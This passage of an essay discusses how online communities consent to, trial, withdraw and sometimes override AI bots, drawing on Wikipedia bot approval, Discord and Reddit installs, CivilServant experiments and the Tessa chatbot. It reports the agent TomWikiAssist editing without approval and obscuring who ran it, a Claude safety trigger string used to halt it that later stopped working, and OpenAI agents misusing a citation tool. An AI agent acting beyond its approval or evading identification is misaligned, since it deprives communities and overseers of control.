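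The group's authority has been controversial. In 2007 an editor tried to abolish it, calling it a self-perpetuating bureaucracy, and Wikipedia then let anyone with the right experience join. The Signpost's *BAG, CU nominations* (2008) reports that open membership ended after a self-appointed member rushed through a bot that broke the policy. Candidates must now advertise on several noticeboards and face seven days of discussion. People who only read Wikipedia have no practical part in these decisions. The policy also exempts formal work by the developers of Wikipedia's software, so it did little to restrain the Wikimedia Foundation's plan for AI summaries.

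### Do the rules work for AI agents?

On 20 March 2026, Wikipedia editors adopted a rule against using language models to generate or rewrite articles, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*. The earlier rule had prohibited only using them to write new articles from scratch. Reporters' Lab's *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* reports that more than 40 editors supported the change. Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models still allows editors to ask a model to suggest improvements to their own writing, if they review the suggestions and the model adds no content of its own. It also makes an exception for translation from other Wikipedias.

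These rules restrict what AI does to articles but don't rule out other uses. A machine-learning program has been undoing vandalism since 2010, and someone could still request approval for a language model that flags suspicious edits for people to check.

AI agents, which choose their own steps towards a goal, fit this system badly. In early March 2026, an account called TomWikiAssist wrote several articles before volunteers recognised the style. It then identified itself as an agent built on Anthropic's model Claude. According to Gizmodo, the agent wrote on its blog that its owner had told it to edit Wikipedia but that it had picked the articles itself. The owner could not easily have filled in a bot request honestly, because nobody knew in advance what the agent would do.

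Wikipedia's rules also treat speed as a warning sign, since older bots edit much faster than people. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* points out that an agent can work at a human pace. An agent can also obscure who is responsible for it. The agent it describes named its supposed operator without being asked, but editors could not safely repeat or rely on the name.

An approval process does not restrain those who ignore it. In October 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation reported that OpenAI's agents had attempted edits without the required disclosure and approval. Some of these edits were attempts to misuse a citation tool to fetch data from other sites. None of the edits was published (Greig, 2026, *Wikimedia Foundation*). The Foundation asked AI companies to make their agents easy to identify so that websites can choose how to deal with them.

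At its July 2026 meeting, Libera.Chat, a chat network popular with free-software projects, reaffirmed a ban on agents that can "wander" and planned to reconsider its policy on language models in January 2027, according to its *Monthly General Meeting, July 2026* (2026). Setting a review date is useful for refusals as well as permissions, because a forum that rejects an unreliable bot may want a better one a year later.

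### One administrator's permission on Discord and Reddit

On Discord, anyone with permission to manage a server can add a bot to it in under a minute, without a trial or discussion with members. They see a list of the powers the bot would have, such as sending messages or removing members, and can refuse some of them. On Reddit, a single moderator with the right permissions can install an app for a whole subreddit.

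Discord's permissions describe what a bot can technically do, whereas Wikipedia approves a bot for a particular purpose. An administrator who lets a bot read messages to translate them also makes it possible for the bot's operator to analyse or store them. The operator's privacy policy may forbid that, but the server's members probably have not read it, and Discord's permission screen would look the same whether or not the policy did.

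Such easy installation is reasonable for a dice-rolling bot among friends. For any bot that stores messages or removes posts, administrators could borrow the parts of Wikipedia's process that take little effort: a public description of the task, a named person who will answer complaints, and an end date. They could post these in the server's announcements channel without setting up an approvals group.

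### Experiments that communities help to design

Members learn more from a trial if somebody measures its effects. *CivilServant* (Matias and Mou, 2018) presents software that lets online communities test their own policies with randomised experiments. The software uses scripted instructions rather than a language model, but a community could test an AI moderator in much the same way.

According to the Citizens and Technology Lab's project website, *CivilServant* (2025), moderators decide which permissions to give the project's bot, communities help design the experiments, and university ethics boards approve the procedures. The software randomly assigns discussions or accounts to different treatments, and the researchers report the results to the community.

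In an experiment on r/science, which had about 13 million subscribers, the bot pinned the forum's rules to the top of randomly chosen discussions. Matias reported in 2019 that pinning the rules increased newcomers' participation by 70 percent on average and their compliance with the rules by more than 8 percentage points.

Matias and Mou studied how two communities publicly discussed the results of their experiments. In these discussions, members could question the evidence before it was used to justify a permanent rule, which is more than the debriefing that research ethics usually requires. Matias and Mou also found that moderators used experiments to change their own practices and their communities' policies, and that other communities and platforms repeated the experiments.

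Moderators' permission is not individual consent. Someone who opened a discussion on r/science could not opt out of seeing a pinned comment. That hardly matters when the comment lists rules that already applied to everyone, but moderators could not use the same procedure to let a chatbot profile members.

The software has since supported studies of partisan conflict, of thanking and welcoming Wikipedia's editors, and of how algorithms handled information about COVID-19. CivilServant's *Gathering the Custodians of the Internet* describes a 2018 summit where the project worked on a community-led research agenda. Matias later worked with Jonathan Zong on Bartleby, a system that contacts people after an online experiment, explains it and lets them remove their data. This gives individuals some power that a moderator's permission does not, but only after the experiment has affected them.

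### What can a community undo?

Switching off an AI system may not return the community to where it was before.

| Deployment | What stopping it restores | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| AI account | Members meet no new posts from it | Stored messages, and doubts about which other accounts are human |
| AI search | Readers return to the original discussions | Bad advice that people have already followed |
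| AI moderator | People make the decisions again | The loss of members who left after unfair bans |
| AI editing | Editors can bring back earlier versions | The loss of volunteers who stopped contributing |
| Training on posts | The company stops collecting new posts | Models that have already learned from the old ones |

Withdrawal also works poorly if it depends on the operator's cooperation. An editor first silenced TomWikiAssist by posting a string of characters that triggers a safety feature in Claude. A second attempt about a week later failed, and an editor found evidence that the operator had changed the code in between. Blocking the account worked better because Wikipedia's administrators controlled the block.

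A trained model is difficult to change, but it can sometimes be withdrawn. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, a photo-storage company, to delete face-recognition models it had built from its users' photos. A company that has kept all the copies of a model can delete it, or retrain it without a community's posts, if it is willing to pay. It cannot recall copies of a model it has published for anyone to download.

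A simple calculation shows why an irreversible deployment needs more support at the start. Suppose a bot would bring a forum one unit of benefit a month if it works well and two units of harm a month if it works badly. Members will use it for a year, and p is the probability that it works well. If they cannot remove it, the expected value is

12p − 24(1 − p),

which is positive only if p is above 2/3. If they can remove a bad bot after a month, the expected value is

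12p − 2(1 − p),

which is positive whenever p is above 1/7. Members can reasonably try a bot that will probably disappoint them, provided that a month is long enough to reveal the problems and that removal ends the harm. Lost trust and stored secrets break the second condition.

The formula covers how confident members should be, but not how many of them must agree. Irreversibility also affects the members who are outvoted. If they lose a vote on a one-month trial, they can argue their case again with better evidence, but a vote to release an archive for training is final for them and for anyone who joins later. A forum might therefore accept a bare majority for the trial and require 90 percent for the release, though even 90 percent could not waive the individual rights of those who refused.

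If permission expires unless members renew it, the deployer has to come back and ask. This also helps forums whose members lack the energy to campaign for a tool's removal. But people come to rely on useful tools. If a photography forum removes a bot that describes pictures for blind members, those members lose their way of taking part. Except in an emergency, the community should hear from the people who depend on a tool and give them time to find a replacement before removing it.

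Members can withdraw some permissions without a community vote. A member who allowed a bot to store her messages can change her mind even if everyone else still likes the bot. The operator should then delete what it holds about her and stop collecting more.

### When the model or the purpose changes

In May 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, shut down its chatbot Tessa after a user reported that it had recommended a daily calorie deficit. Researchers had designed Tessa to give pre-written answers, but Cass, the company that ran it, had later added generative AI. Cass said its contract covered the change, but the charity said nobody had told it and that it would not have approved. An organization's decision to offer people with eating disorders a fixed set of reviewed answers does not show that it would also offer them answers generated by a model.

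Wikipedia's policy lets bot operators fix faults and make small improvements, but they should discuss larger changes, and completely new tasks usually need a new request for approval. For example, a bot approved to remove deleted categories from articles would need another approval to remove deleted files.

A bot that runs on a language model can start behaving differently even though its task stays the same. Suppose a forum approves a bot that summarises long threads. Its supplier then replaces the underlying model, and the new one adds medical advice to the summaries, although the operator has not changed the instructions. Permission for such a bot should therefore name the model. When the model changes, the operator should rerun the examples that members judged before approving the bot, as Botender's saved test cases would allow. If the answers are much the same, a notice to members is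 probably enough.

A change of purpose deserves more suspicion than a change of model. If a company collected messages to improve its translations and now wants to train a general chatbot on them, members who welcomed the translations have not agreed to the chatbot, just as the Havasupai donors had not agreed to schizophrenia research. Nor have members agreed to a new owner if the company is sold, or to a bot making deletions if it previously only suggested them. A useful test is whether someone who agreed to the original description would have a reason to reconsider. Moderators or members should apply this test, because the operator has an interest in answering no.

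### When may a deployer proceed against a refusal?

The claimed importance of the research did not justify the Zurich experiment, but some refusals do have to be overridden. The intervention should then be necessary, meaning that nothing the community would accept can prevent the harm, and it should intrude as little as possible. The deployer should tell members about it and let them appeal to a person who can reverse the decision. The deployer also needs the authority to act, which a good cause does not provide. A platform owner or a court may be entitled to overrule a forum's moderators even when a company that wants to deploy a bot is not.

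The clearest ground for overriding a community's decision is a legal duty to deal with illegal material. A forum cannot vote to host images of child sexual abuse. Such images are commonly found by hash-matching, which compares a digital fingerprint of each uploaded file with fingerprints of known illegal images. This does not require software to interpret members' conversations.

Owners sometimes overstate what the law demands. American law requires platforms to report child sexual abuse images when they learn of them, but not to search for them. The EU's Digital Services Act imposes no general duty to monitor what users post. An owner who cites the law as a reason to have a language model read every private message should therefore name the specific duty.

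Software that interprets language also makes more mistakes than software that recognises a known file. In a July 2026 series on automated moderation, the digital-rights group EFF cites leaked Meta documents reporting that the company's software for detecting terrorist material wrongly deleted non-violent Arabic content 77 percent of the time. EFF wants companies to disclose how they use automation, audit it for bias and have people decide appeals. It also opposes laws that effectively force platforms to moderate automatically. The owner may need to keep an investigation secret from a suspect who could destroy evidence, but it can still tell everyone what kinds of scanning it uses.

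Another ground is protecting some members from the rest. Suppose most members of a hobby forum enjoy mocking its few gay members, and the moderators refuse any tool against abuse. A tool that hides the insults only from members who switch it on needs nobody else's permission. People have often built such tools for themselves, and *Modular Politics* (2020) describes community members testing protections against harassers. If someone posts a victim's address, a private filter is not enough, because everyone else can still read it. The owner should then remove the post even if the moderators object.

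The owner should ask the people it means to protect before doing more. EFF warns that automated moderation can wrongly suppress legitimate posts by LGBTQ people, so a forum-wide filter might silence the members who needed help. An appeal to the forum's own moderators would be useless here, because they are part of the problem.

Harm to outsiders can justify overriding even a unanimous community. If members of a private group exchange intimate pictures of former partners and refuse scanning, they protect only themselves, and they have no authority to waive the rights of the people in the pictures. Blocking such pictures may require little intrusion. With the service StopNCII, a victim makes a digital fingerprint of a picture on her own device, and participating platforms can block matching copies without receiving the original from her. Anyone whose picture is blocked by mistake needs a quick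 way to have a person check it.

This ground requires a serious and specific harm, because almost every forum affects outsiders somehow. Reviews on a food forum can cost a restaurant chain money, but that doesn't entitle the chain to run AI accounts there after the forum has refused them. If the reviews are false, the chain can reply openly or go to court.

A community's refusal is hardest to judge when its norms endanger its own members. In some eating-disorder forums, people encourage each other to eat less and share ways to hide it. Their moderators may reject any AI that steers members towards treatment. Many members are ill, some are children, and the illness can make help look like a threat, so the refusal is weaker evidence of what members would want if they were well.

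But heavy-handed intervention can make things worse. *#thyghgapp* (Chancellor, Pater and colleagues, 2016) examined what happened after Instagram restricted tags that promoted eating disorders. Users invented misspelled versions, and posts under those tags attracted more engagement and contained more toxic and self-harming material. The study could not show that the restrictions caused all of this, since the people who moved to the new tags may already have been more seriously ill. The findings are still a reason to doubt that an unwanted AI moderator would simply make a dangerous forum safe.

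An owner could first stop recommending these forums to newcomers, which requires no AI among the members. The owner could then show a labelled link to a helpline and use software to alert trained people to posts that suggest an immediate risk to life. Secret AI accounts that pose as fellow patients would be much harder to justify, because if they were discovered, members could come to distrust real offers of help. Recovery groups use much of the same vocabulary as dangerous ones, so a person should review any removal, and members should be able to explain what they meant.

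### When should a deployer decline an agreement?

A deployer may also have to refuse a community that consents. Wikipedia's approvals group can reject a popular bot if it is not harmless, and a company should apply the same standard to itself. If a forum that promotes extreme fasting asks for a chatbot trained on its favourite replies, unanimous support does not make it acceptable to supply one. The bot would be dangerous partly because it would give members the replies they want.

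Members' agreement also does not cover outsiders, such as the former spouses described in a divorce forum's archive. If a company wants to train on the archive but cannot leave out the stories about them or remove identifying details, it should decline the archive even if every member has offered it.

Sometimes the deployer knows about risks that members do not. It may have seen the bot give dangerous answers in tests, or know that it cannot afford to monitor the bot at night. Telling members often solves the problem, because an informed community can refuse the bot or ask for changes. But a warning isn't enough when the members in most danger are least able to weigh it. A forum for suicidal people might accept an unreliable counselling bot because its members have nobody else to talk to.

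Members can also come to depend on a service that the company cannot keep running. Lonely members may grow attached to a bot with a memory and a personality, then lose it when the company runs out of money. A company that expects only six months of funding should offer something people can lose without much distress, such as a tool that finds old threads.

Deploying AI that a community has rejected is more intrusive than withholding AI it has approved, because members can usually find AI elsewhere but cannot easily avoid a bot in their own forum. Withholding it can still seem patronising, and just as arrogant, because adults are entitled to take risks. The difference in intrusiveness is smaller when only the platform owner can provide a tool, such as captions for deaf members on its video chats. An owner that refuses such a request should give the members its reasons and a chance to respond.
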